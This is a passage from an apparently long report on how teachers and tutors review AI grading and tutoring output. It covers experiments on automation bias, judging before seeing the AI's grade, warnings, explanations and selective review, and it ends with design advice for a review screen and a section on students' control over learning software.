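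Trainees rated the AI's comments more highly if they thought a person had written them, but this belief did not affect how much of the advice they used. They used more of the AI's advice than of anyone else's, and only the researchers' rating of a comment's quality was significantly associated with use.

This differs from the Greek result, in which the label changed what teachers did. The difference may be because a comment gives reasons that readers can assess, while a score of 5 out of 10 does not. The trainees were also revising a learning goal, not deciding a student's grade.

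In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers compared three unlabelled scores for each of ten pieces of work from a design course: one from a teaching assistant, one from an AI and one that combined the two. The teaching assistant's score was the most popular for six pieces and the AI's for four, while the combined score never came first. The scores teachers preferred were not necessarily accurate.

### Deciding before or after seeing the AI's answer

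A school can show teachers the software's answer immediately or ask them to make their own decision first. Wang, Ni and colleagues compared the two approaches with 59 trainee teachers in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The trainees predicted the final grades of 25 students from eight facts about each, including absences, study time and earlier grades. One group saw the AI's prediction before deciding. The other group decided first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answers.

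Whether trainees saw the AI's answer before or after making their own decision made no significant difference to their accuracy. When a trainee's decision matched the AI's, the average error was 0.80 grade points in both groups. When the decisions differed, it was 0.99 for trainees who saw the AI's answer first and 0.82 for those who decided first. Deciding first may help when a person disagrees with the software, but the difference could easily be chance. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because trainees who saw the AI's answer first may have agreed with it because they had seen it.

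Trainees who decided first were less confident in their final answers. Wang and colleagues treat this as a drawback and suggest designing systems to maintain confidence. Their statistical model partly supports this, linking lower confidence to lower trust in the AI, and lower trust to larger errors. But it also links higher confidence directly to larger errors, so some loss of confidence may be beneficial. Several of the model's indirect effects were not statistically significant.

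The task is more like a counsellor's work with dropout scores than like marking, because the trainees predicted an outcome without reading any student work. The study also had no group that worked without AI.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with real essays. Ten trainee teachers with no marking experience and five experienced teachers marked 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's score, confidence and explanation, and could change their marks.

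The researchers measured how closely each person's marks agreed with the scores that experienced teachers had originally given. Their measure, quadratic weighted kappa, works as follows:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa squares each disagreement, so a difference of four marks counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. Its value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

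| Who marked the essays | Alone | After seeing the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Five experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The AI | 0.73 | not applicable |

Only the trainees' improvement was statistically significant, not the experienced teachers'. Xiao and colleagues found no significant difference between trainees with the AI and experienced teachers without it, and from this they conclude that the AI raised trainees to expert level. But an experiment with only fifteen people could easily have missed a real difference.

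The table also shows that trainees with the AI agreed less with the original scores than the AI alone did, so they would have done better by copying its scores. The experienced teachers did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone, but with only five teachers, this result is encouraging rather than conclusive.

Some of the improvement may have come from marking the essays twice, since no group reconsidered its marks without the AI. The researchers had also trained the AI on scores from the same collection of essays. It may have learned the habits of the people who gave those scores, in which case moving towards its scores would raise agreement without necessarily making the marks fairer. Xiao and colleagues did not report how often someone abandoned a good mark because of the AI, which they list as a question for further research.

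The AI was least useful on essays where its confidence was low. Its kappa on those essays was 0.55, compared with 0.57 for the trainees and 0.68 for the experienced teachers. This supports sending such essays to people, as Texas does, and especially to experienced teachers. The five teachers rated the confidence values as the most helpful part of the system.

### Comments and scores in real classrooms

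In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried an AI grading platform with their own classes. The teachers set 58 assessments in 33 classrooms and received 936 pieces of work. They could let students see the AI's comments and resubmit, or allow only one attempt. Either way, the teacher reviewed the AI's output before returning a grade.

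Teachers generally preferred the AI's comments to its scores. A marine biology teacher had set an assessment worth 10 points, but the platform marked some students out of 20. An engineering teacher complained that the platform deducted points for things not in the rubric. Several teachers used the comments as a first draft and rewrote them, and one asked the AI to turn its comments into a single paragraph in a "teacher voice".

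Teachers still had mixed opinions of the comments. Of the 13 teachers who returned surveys, weighted so that each counted equally, 57% considered the comments clear and useful and 42% did not. About 18% called them incorrect or misleading. Teachers were happier with the AI-written rubrics. Over 60% used them, mostly with minor changes, and none made major changes.

In the median classroom, the platform scored 92% of the submitted work. Tian and colleagues do not report how many of those scores the teachers changed. The faults teachers described, such as a mark out of the wrong total, were easy to see. A plausible score that was two points too low would have been much harder to notice. It is therefore unclear whether teachers who distrusted the scores corrected the inaccurate ones.

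The teachers were volunteers, and two authors worked for a company, Hensun Innovation. Both facts might have biased the findings in the platform's favour, so the teachers' complaints are more convincing than their praise.

A science teacher asked a class whether the AI could grade everything, and the students all said no. They wanted the teacher to read their work and notice their jokes, although they liked the idea of checking a draft with the AI first. The teacher thought the AI's comments were better than the teacher's own. In another class, students saw positive comments with a low score and asked whether the grade was right. Such questions can expose errors the teacher missed, but only if students see the comments and feel able to ask.

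Teachers in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) also disagreed about marking. Some accepted AI marking if they could give the program a set standard and check its work against that. One gave it the grading criteria and then decided which of its suggestions were practical. Others refused to let AI mark even quizzes with an answer key. Better accuracy would not answer their objection, because they saw marking partly as a way to show students that the teacher had made an effort. One expected students to think that a teacher who admitted using AI did not work hard.

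Other objections concern facts about the student. One teacher in that study worried that AI would fail a student who had been in hospital, because it had no information about the illness. Teachers in the Greek experiment raised similar cases, including learning difficulties and abuse at home. These are good reasons to let a teacher extend a deadline or allow a retake. It is less clear whether they justify a higher grade, since a grade is also meant to show other people what the student can do.

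### A semester of reviewing an AI assistant

Faas and colleagues followed statistics tutors who had to review at least five anonymous conversations a week between students and an AI assistant. The tutors wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved in each conversation. They did this for about three months, alongside teaching tutorials and marking exercises.

The tutors could manage the workload and had plenty of freedom in how they worked, but they found the task repetitive. They called it "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", meaning that a tutor's job was to help students, not to supervise software. The tutors mentioned the task less and less at their weekly meetings.

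The tutors also could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before exposing students to any changes, so the team used it to change the assistant only once, in week nine. Until then, a tutor could report the same fault every week and see the assistant repeat it. This problem differs from the habit of skipping checks that usually find nothing wrong, because these tutors did find things to criticise, but their criticism seemed to change nothing.

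The reviewers also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. Reviewers cannot easily judge whether a hint gives away too much, for example, unless someone has decided how much help students should get.

After six weeks, the researchers held a workshop with the tutors and then made six changes, which they introduced together in week nine.

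| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by length and similar criteria | Seven of the eight valued the choice, but the work still felt repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | Tutors felt more connected to one another and wanted similar contact with students |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their reviews | Tutors valued the comments but wanted them more often |
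| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Tutors had little need for it, though one used it to take difficult cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student concerned | Students could not reply, and one tutor used it to correct the AI instead |
| Change to the assistant | Used the tutors' feedback to make the assistant's explanations shorter and its hints less revealing | Tutors saw more purpose in the work but wanted continual changes |

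Unlike the first five, which are changes to the screen, the last changes the assistant itself, which may be why it helped tutors see the point of the task. But they remained unsure whether any particular piece of feedback mattered, since they couldn't tell from one update in a semester. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for a missing connection between a reviewer's feedback and the system's behaviour.

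A better screen could not settle the disagreement over standards either. It can display a rule or show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team has to decide the rule. If the team doesn't, whichever tutor opens the conversation decides.

In the questionnaires, all but one tutor reported feeling more competent at the task after the changes. However, all but one also rated their connection with other people the same as before or lower, even though they had praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new feature may have made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked. The study had only eight tutors, about three weeks of use and no comparison group, so the ratings cannot show which change helped. End-of-semester pressure may also have affected the ratings.

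The study covers the tutors' experience and does not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so bored tutors might still have been accurate. However, some tutors said they learned from the assistant's answers, which could make them less independent judges of its output. A tutor who learned a way to explain regression from the assistant may be slow to notice when that explanation misleads a student.

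### A decade of dropout labels in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's labels sorted pupils by risk fairly well, but seven in ten pupils with a red label graduated on time, so the label was a poor guide for a counsellor judging what would happen to any one pupil.

Counsellors also had good reason to consult more recent information. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, the scores used data from the previous school year. The pandemic cancelled the 2020 tests, so the state scored that autumn's eighth graders with results from sixth grade. A counsellor might know that a pupil had since stopped attending, or had settled down after a bad year.

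Changing the test could also affect the labels. When the state added a new exam to the calculation for 2016–17, the margins of error grew. More pupils were rated moderate risk and fewer were rated high or low, although the pupils themselves had not necessarily changed. Some pupils had no score because of missing data, and the department warned schools not to assume that they were safe.

The dashboard gave counsellors some idea of where to start. It rated attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results separately, so a counsellor could see, for instance, that a pupil had missed more than 20 days. But as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes, the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores.

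Perdomo and colleagues could not establish that the high-risk label raised graduation rates, because their estimate ranged from a small fall to a larger rise. Counsellors may have ignored the labels, already known which pupils were struggling, or offered help that did not work. Nobody systematically recorded what schools did, so the graduation figures cannot show which of these explanations apply.

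The estimate is also narrow, because it compares pupils just on either side of the cutoff, who had nearly the same scores. Counsellors could see the scores as well as the colours, and schools could set their own cutoff. If a counsellor offered help to everyone with a score below 80, whatever their colour, the system might have helped many pupils without producing a difference at the state's cutoff.

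In its October 2023 letter announcing the withdrawal, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called it a pause and said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. The letter included no assessment of the system's accuracy, fairness or effect. The department also paused a related system that identified pupils who might not be ready for college or work. In August 2026 the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the future of both systems.

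### What experiments and field studies can measure

An experiment can establish what caused a difference because the researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. They can also include a known error. Goulas and colleagues could measure how far each teacher's grade was from the fair grade because they had written the checklist. In a classroom, nobody knows which grades are wrong unless someone marks the work again.

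Field studies show what happens before a reviewer looks at an error. Every teacher in the Greek experiment saw the wrong grade and had nothing else to do, but the statistics tutors chose which conversations to read and skipped most of them. However good they were, they would have missed a serious mistake in a conversation they didn't open. Only field studies can show that reviewers lose interest over a semester, or that students want their teacher to read their jokes.

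| Study | Was there a right answer to compare with? | Real students affected? | Amount of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Yes, the checklist | No | One grade per teacher |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, students' actual final grades | No | 25 predictions per trainee |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes, earlier teachers' scores | No | 50 essays per person, marked twice |
| Tian and colleagues | No | Yes | 936 pieces of work in total |
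| Faas and colleagues | No | Yes | At least five conversations a week per tutor |
| Wisconsin's dropout labels | Yes, whether pupils graduated on time | Yes | About a decade, with no systematic record of reviews |

None of these studies reports what share of errors reviewers catch or what share of correct recommendations they wrongly change. The Greek teachers saw only wrong grades, so they could not have changed a correct one. Xiao and colleagues had each person's marks before and after the AI's advice and might have been able to estimate both shares, but they published overall agreement instead. A school therefore cannot use these rates from the research to decide whether its own reviews are worthwhile.

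### Registered trials

Researchers can register a trial by publishing their plan in advance, which makes it harder to change the research question after seeing the results. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered the Greek experiment this way in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. Members of the same team have since registered two more trials of AI grading, but neither appears to have reported results.

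*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to supplying the missing numbers. In the planned trial, about 1,500 teachers would grade several short pieces of work, each shown with no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with a short explanation and some information about the task and rubric. Some of the AI's grades would be right and others wrong, so the trial could measure how often teachers reject good advice and how often they reject bad advice. It would also include a group without AI, which the first experiment lacked. The registry listed the trial's end date as January 2026 but showed no results that March.

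The second, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), is about whether AI reduces or increases bias. The plan was for 3,000 teachers to mark identical handwritten work under different student names. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant the researchers set up to be either fair or harsh. If teachers give lower marks to some names, the trial could show whether a fair assistant narrows the difference and whether a harsh one widens it. The trial was due to end in July 2026, but in August Monash Business School still described research on AI and teachers' grading biases as a future project.

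## How the review screen can help or hinder an override

Suppose a marking program proposes a grade for an essay and a teacher reviews it. One screen fills in the program's grade beside a large "Confirm" button. To change the grade, the teacher has to open a menu, choose another grade, select a reason and type a comment. A second screen shows only the essay until the teacher enters a grade, then shows the program's grade next to the teacher's. The teacher can override the program on either screen, but a tired teacher will probably accept more doubtful grades on the first.

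Researchers have tested several of these design choices, mostly with students and online workers, on tasks much simpler than marking an essay.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people stop and think just as they are about to decide. Doctors, for example, use checklists and short pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

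Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others faced one of three obstacles:

- they made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their answer
- they waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear
- they saw the advice only if they clicked a button to request it

A comparison group had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
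| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the obstacles more than tripled the share of right answers. But people who faced the obstacles did much worse on those questions than the group with no AI, so the wrong advice still misled many of them. The three obstacles did not differ significantly in effect, so the experiment gives a school no reason to prefer one.

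Overall accuracy barely changed, perhaps because people who had to think first also made less use of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% if they had to think first. That gap is calculated from rounded averages and could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters more with a more accurate AI. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of 69% for people who saw the advice at once and 65% for those who had to think first.

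People also found the system more complex with an obstacle, rating its complexity at 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 without one. They trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but these differences were not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their best evidence is a correlation in which people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A school that chose its marking software by asking teachers which screen they preferred could therefore end up with the one that leads them to miss more errors.

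The obstacles also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with an obstacle, compared with 2% without one. For people who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% could easily be due to chance. Both groups improved at the easier task of finding the right ingredient.

In the closest test with teachers, by Wang and colleagues, deciding first did not make trainees significantly more accurate. The trainees judged each student from a short list of facts, but a teacher marking essays has to read each one in full. At five minutes an essay, judging thirty essays first takes two and a half hours, about as long as marking them without the program, so the teacher gets a second opinion but saves little time.

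A compulsory delay takes less time. Thirty seconds per essay adds 15 minutes for the class, but the delay doesn't ensure that the teacher uses it to review the essay.

### Pointing to a problem or proposing an answer

A marking program could also highlight a paragraph that needs a close look instead of proposing a grade. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in chess, with about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. At critical moments in some games, the software showed the player the best move, which the researchers call an *action signal*. In other games, it only told the player that the decision was important (an *attention signal*). Players also played some games without help.

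Both signals led to better results than no help. The action signal improved the immediate move more than the attention signal did, but players made more mistakes on the moves that followed and took longer over them. Play remained stronger after the attention signal. Poulidis and colleagues suggest that players who receive the answer stop thinking the position through and are unprepared when the help ends. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues describe a related problem: the best move is best only if the player also finds the best follow-up, which a person may not manage.

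Essays depend on one another much less than chess moves do, so accepting one grade should not make the next essay harder to mark. The closer parallel to the next chess move is the work that follows a grade. A teacher who accepts a program's 5 out of 10 still has to write comments that justify the grade and explain it to a disappointed student, which is difficult if the teacher has not worked out why the essay deserves a 5.

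Expertise made a large difference. Attention signals alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, but they helped weaker players less. An experienced teacher might need only a highlighted paragraph, but a new teaching assistant might not know what is wrong with it.

The chess software was almost always right, so the experiment does not show whether attention signals help people catch bad advice. These signals do not suggest a grade, so a reviewer cannot copy a wrong one from them. But a teacher who reads only the highlighted paragraphs will miss any problem elsewhere, which would be an omission error.

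### Confidence figures

In one version of the meal experiment, the explanation also stated the AI's confidence when it was low: "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion". This made no significant difference to how people performed, but the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Teachers may value a confidence figure even if it does not change what they do. In the essay-scoring experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the experienced teachers liked the figure best of all the system's features. But the experiment had no version that left the figure out, so nobody knows whether these teachers would have accepted more bad scores without it.

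Teachers may also not know what the confidence figure means. "80% confident" could mean that 80 in 100 such grades match an experienced teacher's exactly, or only that 80 in 100 come within a mark. A clearer screen would show "In last term's check, teachers changed 20 of 100 grades like this one". The school would have to run that check and repeat it after each major update.

### Warnings about AI error

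A written warning takes almost no effort to add. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants judged whether fictitious tissue samples showed a disease by deciding whether each had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples for them and was wrong about 10, always those with the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

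The first experiment had 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The second experiment, with 198 online participants, compared no warning with a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third, with 243, repeated this comparison and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table gives the error rate on the kind of sample the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

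| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasise the risk of error rather than the accuracy rate. Their results lean in that direction, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. With or without the warning, people using the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone.

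In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had the AI's help said they had noticed mistakes in its advice. On average, those people estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, yet they still followed it on about a third of the samples it got wrong.

The errors also continued after the AI was turned off. A teacher who has spent a term with a program that undervalues humour might similarly start to mark humorous essays down without its help. In the third experiment, the unwarned group still differed significantly from the unassisted group at this stage, but the warned group did not. The researchers take this as a sign that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias, but the evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

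In the first experiment, information about the AI's accuracy did not seem to make people reject its correct labels. But counting colours is easy, and a teacher who is unsure about an essay might respond to the same information by changing grades that were right. A warning about accuracy is worth including because it is easy to add, but a school should not rely on it to keep teachers checking.

### Why explanations can increase misplaced trust

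An explanation gives the reviewer something to check. If the explanation is that an essay lost marks because it cites no evidence, the teacher can look for evidence and reject the grade if they find any. But the explanation also makes the program look competent. A teacher who sees a fluent paragraph in the language of the rubric may assume that the program analyzed the essay thoroughly, and confirm the grade without checking the essay.

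In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied both effects with 200 online participants. Each person judged whether twelve used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw which of the car's features had led the AI to its answer. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, across the twelve cars, people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one about once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

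After the task, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how far it was responsible for the result. Explanations made the reasoning seem clearer. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how clarity was related to following wrong advice, both directly and through the other two ratings:

total = direct link + link through trust + link through responsibility

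total = −0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327) = 0.173

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found its reasoning clearer followed less wrong advice. But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI's competence more (0.796) and to hold it more responsible for the result (0.664), and both went with following more wrong advice (0.265 for trust and 0.327 for responsibility). Together, these two indirect links outweighed the direct benefit, so overall, greater clarity went with following slightly more wrong advice.

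The same explanation can therefore help a teacher understand a grade and make the teacher less inclined to question it. The effect on the teacher's sense of responsibility may be more worrying in a school, because a teacher who feels that the program has made and justified the decision has less reason to prepare to defend it.

The experiment does not prove this account, though it is plausible. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the trust or the sense of responsibility, and people who had just followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify themselves. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. "Clarity" meant how clear the reasoning seemed, not how well people understood it. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations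 made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Explanations should be easier to check. A reviewer can check "found no source for the claim in paragraph 3" in seconds, but "weak use of evidence" is hard to verify without rereading the essay. Matschak and colleagues also suggest telling users where explanations tend to be imprecise, and keeping explanations visually separate from anything that looks like an endorsement, such as a green tick. They did not test either idea.

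### Defaults, extra steps and reasons

The default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A program can fill in its own grade or leave the box empty, and it can release an unreviewed grade at the deadline or hold it back. Filling in the grade saves typing, but makes a grade the teacher has considered look the same as one the teacher has ignored. Holding grades back keeps unreviewed grades from reaching students, but delays results when a teacher falls behind. A "Confirm all" button lets the teacher accept thirty grades with less effort than it takes to reject one.

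The number of steps matters for a similar reason. If confirming a grade takes two seconds and changing it takes 40, a teacher with doubts about six grades can save nearly four minutes by confirming them all. Buçinca, Matschak, Vicente and their colleagues did not vary the default or the number of steps, so their experiments cannot show how many overrides such a difference would prevent.

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the extra work of entering a correction discouraged bad overrides as well as good ones. If the program is very accurate, this could raise average accuracy. But whether a teacher corrects a student's wrong grade would then depend on how much energy the teacher has left that evening.

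If teachers must write a reason for an override so that a second person can check it, but can accept the program's grade without writing anything, overriding takes even more effort. Matschak and colleagues propose the opposite, that people should justify changing their own judgement to match the AI's. A fairer rule would require a one-sentence reason whenever the teacher's first grade differs from the program's, whichever grade the teacher finally chooses. If the grades differ on ten of thirty essays and each sentence takes half a minute, the rule adds five minutes.

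### Sending only the doubtful work to a person

*Selective review* means that software handles most cases and sends a person only those that seem doubtful. In Texas, a person reviews essays that the state's engine scores with low confidence. Software can also have several AI models mark the same work and send a person the answers on which their marks differ most.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested this trigger with five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They averaged the models' marks to get a final mark and compared it with marks from people. For each type of work, they measured whether the answers with the most disagreement were also those with the largest errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings by disagreement and by error matched perfectly, and 0 would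 mean that they were unrelated.

| Type of work | Correlation between disagreement and error | Value of sending the most disputed work to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | 0.85 | The top 20% contained 59% of the error |
| 771 university exam questions | 0.40 | Weaker link |
| 1,400 scientific plots | 0.13 | No better than choosing at random |
| Essays in 55 scripts | −0.28 | Worse than choosing at random |

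Before review, the average error on the school and textbook questions was 12.7% of the available marks. If a person reviewed 20% of the answers, 41% of the error would remain in the other 80%, where the average error would be about 6.5% (12.7 × 0.41/0.80). Reviewing only 5% of the answers would catch 19% of the error.

The trigger works well there because most of these questions have one right answer, so if two models disagree about whether a student found it, at least one must be wrong. Essays have no single right answer, and the five people who marked them differed by an average of 6.84 marks out of 100 and hardly agreed on which scripts were better. Models that disagree about an essay may just be weighting its qualities differently, as people do. People did mark the plots consistently, but the models' remaining errors on them were small and no more common where the models disagreed.

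Some triggers may still work for essays. The AI that Xiao and colleagues tested marked less accurately when its confidence was low. But experienced teachers agreed reasonably well on how to mark those essays, and the AI had learned from scores for similar ones. A school should therefore check whether its own teachers agree about a task, and whether the trigger finds real errors in it, before using the trigger to choose which essays a person reads.

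Even a good trigger misses errors on which every model agrees. When the models marked the school and textbook questions without an answer key, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, and no marks to nine answers that people had given full marks. These answers would come last in the queue for review. A bad answer key is worse. When Yeadon and colleagues deliberately supplied false solutions, the average error rose to almost 32% of the available marks, compared with about 8% with the right solutions. The faulty file at Bar-Ilan had a similar effect on real students. Reviewing a random sample of undisputed answers would give a school some chance of noticing such a fault.

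The results for school and textbook questions are probably optimistic because they assume that human reviewers always give the right mark to the answers they receive. Earlier AI models wrote all the answers to the structured questions, and real students may make errors that the marking models handle differently.

### The Spanish AI agency's advice

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to meeting the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it as European standards develop. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every result before it takes effect, even when there are many results. It is wary of systems that act first and let a person reverse the result later, because some harm is hard to undo.

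That advice conflicts with selective review if the undisputed grades go straight to students. A school could have a teacher confirm those grades in bulk, but this would satisfy the wording of the advice without anyone checking the work. For a short quiz that counts towards a grade, carefully reviewing the disputed answers and a random sample of the rest may protect students better than rushing through every answer.

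AESIA also recommends recording both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. A marking system could also record the teacher's initial grade, which would show when the program had changed the teacher's mind. To counter automation bias, the guide suggests a mode that produces deliberate errors so that an institution can see whether staff catch them. It restricts this mode to test environments, since an error planted in live marking could reach a student.

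The guide recommends that explanations use plain language suited to each reader and include *counterfactuals*, which describe what would have changed the result. A marking program might display that an essay would have earned a B if it had discussed a second source. A teacher can quickly check this against the essay and notice if it does discuss one.

The guide does not cover display order, defaults or the number of steps in an override, so a provider could follow it and still build the screen with the large "Confirm" button.

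### A screen for marking essays

A school that applied these findings to essays that count towards a final grade might ask for a screen that works as follows:

1. The teacher sees the essay and the rubric, with one line at the top stating how many of the program's grades teachers found wrong in the last check.
2. The teacher reads the essay and enters a provisional grade. Until then, the program's grade stays hidden.
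3. The program's grade appears beside the teacher's in the same size and colour, and the screen preselects neither. For each criterion, the program links to the passage it relied on. It also lists any page it could not read.
4. If the grades match, the teacher confirms with one click. If they differ, the teacher picks either grade or enters a new one, and writes a sentence explaining the choice.
5. The system stores the teacher's first grade, the program's grade and the final one. It holds back every grade that a teacher has not confirmed, and lets the teacher reopen a grade later.

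The screen has no button for confirming the whole class at once. It also does not use disagreement between AI models to choose which essays the teacher reads, because that method did worse than chance on the physics essays.

Each feature has a drawback, and the experiments behind most of them did not involve teachers. The times in the table are based on thirty essays at five minutes each.

| Design choice | Price | Who took part in the experiments |
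|---|---|---|
| Teacher judges first | About two and a half hours of reading; possibly some good advice rejected | Online workers; trainee teachers, who predicted grades rather than marking |
| Compulsory 30-second delay | 15 minutes and probably some annoyance | Online workers |
| Highlighting a problem without proposing a grade | More thinking for the teacher; less help for beginners | Chess players |
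| Confidence figure | A regular check to give the figure a meaning | Online workers; Xiao's teachers used one, but always with other features |
| Explanation | Reading time; possibly more trust in wrong grades | Online participants |
| Warning about errors | A few seconds; the effect may be small | University students and online participants |
| Extra work for each override | Fewer good overrides as well as fewer bad ones | Online workers |
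| Empty grade box and equal steps | A few more clicks per essay | Not varied in these experiments |
| Selective review | Nobody reads the undisputed work | No reviewers; the researchers calculated the effect from existing marks |

Nobody in these experiments used all the features together, and some could interfere with one another. A teacher who has to read the student's work first, write reasons and open linked passages may start entering a hasty provisional grade just to see the program's grade. A better screen also cannot make up for a heavy workload or for feedback that changes nothing, as the statistics tutors who reviewed an AI assistant found.

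A school that cannot have teachers judge every essay before seeing the program's grade could hide the grade on only some of them. These should include every essay that the program proposes to fail. A small error matters most just below the pass mark, but a badly underscored essay may be far below it. The school should also hide the grades of some essays that the program has passed, picked at random. Otherwise, teachers would soon realise that a hidden grade means a fail.

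## What control students keep over learning software

Students can seldom reject the exercises and hints that adaptive software chooses, the way a teacher can reject a grade that a marking program proposes. How much control students have depends on what the provider built and which settings the school switched on.

Some of the choices on a student's screen have very little effect. A choice supports learner autonomy only if the student understands it, can act on it and isn't penalised for it.

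| Decision | A choice in name only | A choice the student can use |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The student sets a weekly target, but the exercises stay the same | The student picks which skill to work on first, and the plan changes |
| Next task | Two buttons lead to nearly identical exercises | The screen states what each exercise practises and how long it usually takes |
| Difficulty | The student can report that work is "too hard", with no effect | The student can switch to an easier exercise and return to the harder one later |
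| Timing of help | Every hint costs marks | The student can ask for a hint after a first attempt at no cost |
| Use of data | The student must accept every use of the data to open the homework | The student can refuse optional uses and still do the homework |
| Using the software at all | The student can refuse, but then has nothing to hand in | A version without the software covers the same work |

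Schools normally set the curriculum, the exam date and the standard for passing a unit, and they also control much of the data use. State schools in the EU and UK generally process pupils' data to carry out their public duties, not because pupils consented, so pupils can object to the processing but can't stop it simply by refusing. Providers have less justification for collecting more data than a lesson needs. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission obtained an order barring Edmodo, a classroom platform, from requiring children to hand over unnecessary personal data to take part in an activity.

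Giving students a usable alternative to AI software takes work. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider Washington state pilot that produced Tian and colleagues' grading results. The 21 teachers designed each activity in two parallel versions, one with AI and one without, and more than 600 students could choose the version without AI with no effect on their standing in class. The teachers were paid volunteers who spent five to ten hours a week on the pilot. If a school buys the same software but does not allow time for preparing the version without AI, its students may be unable to use the opt-out it offers.

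### What happens when students choose

On average, giving students more control over educational software has made almost no difference to how much they learn. *Learner-Control Effects* (1996) pooled 24 studies and found a small negative effect. According to Education Week (2014), Karich, Burns and Maki updated that work with 18 studies from 1996 to 2012, eight of which included school-age pupils. They found an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

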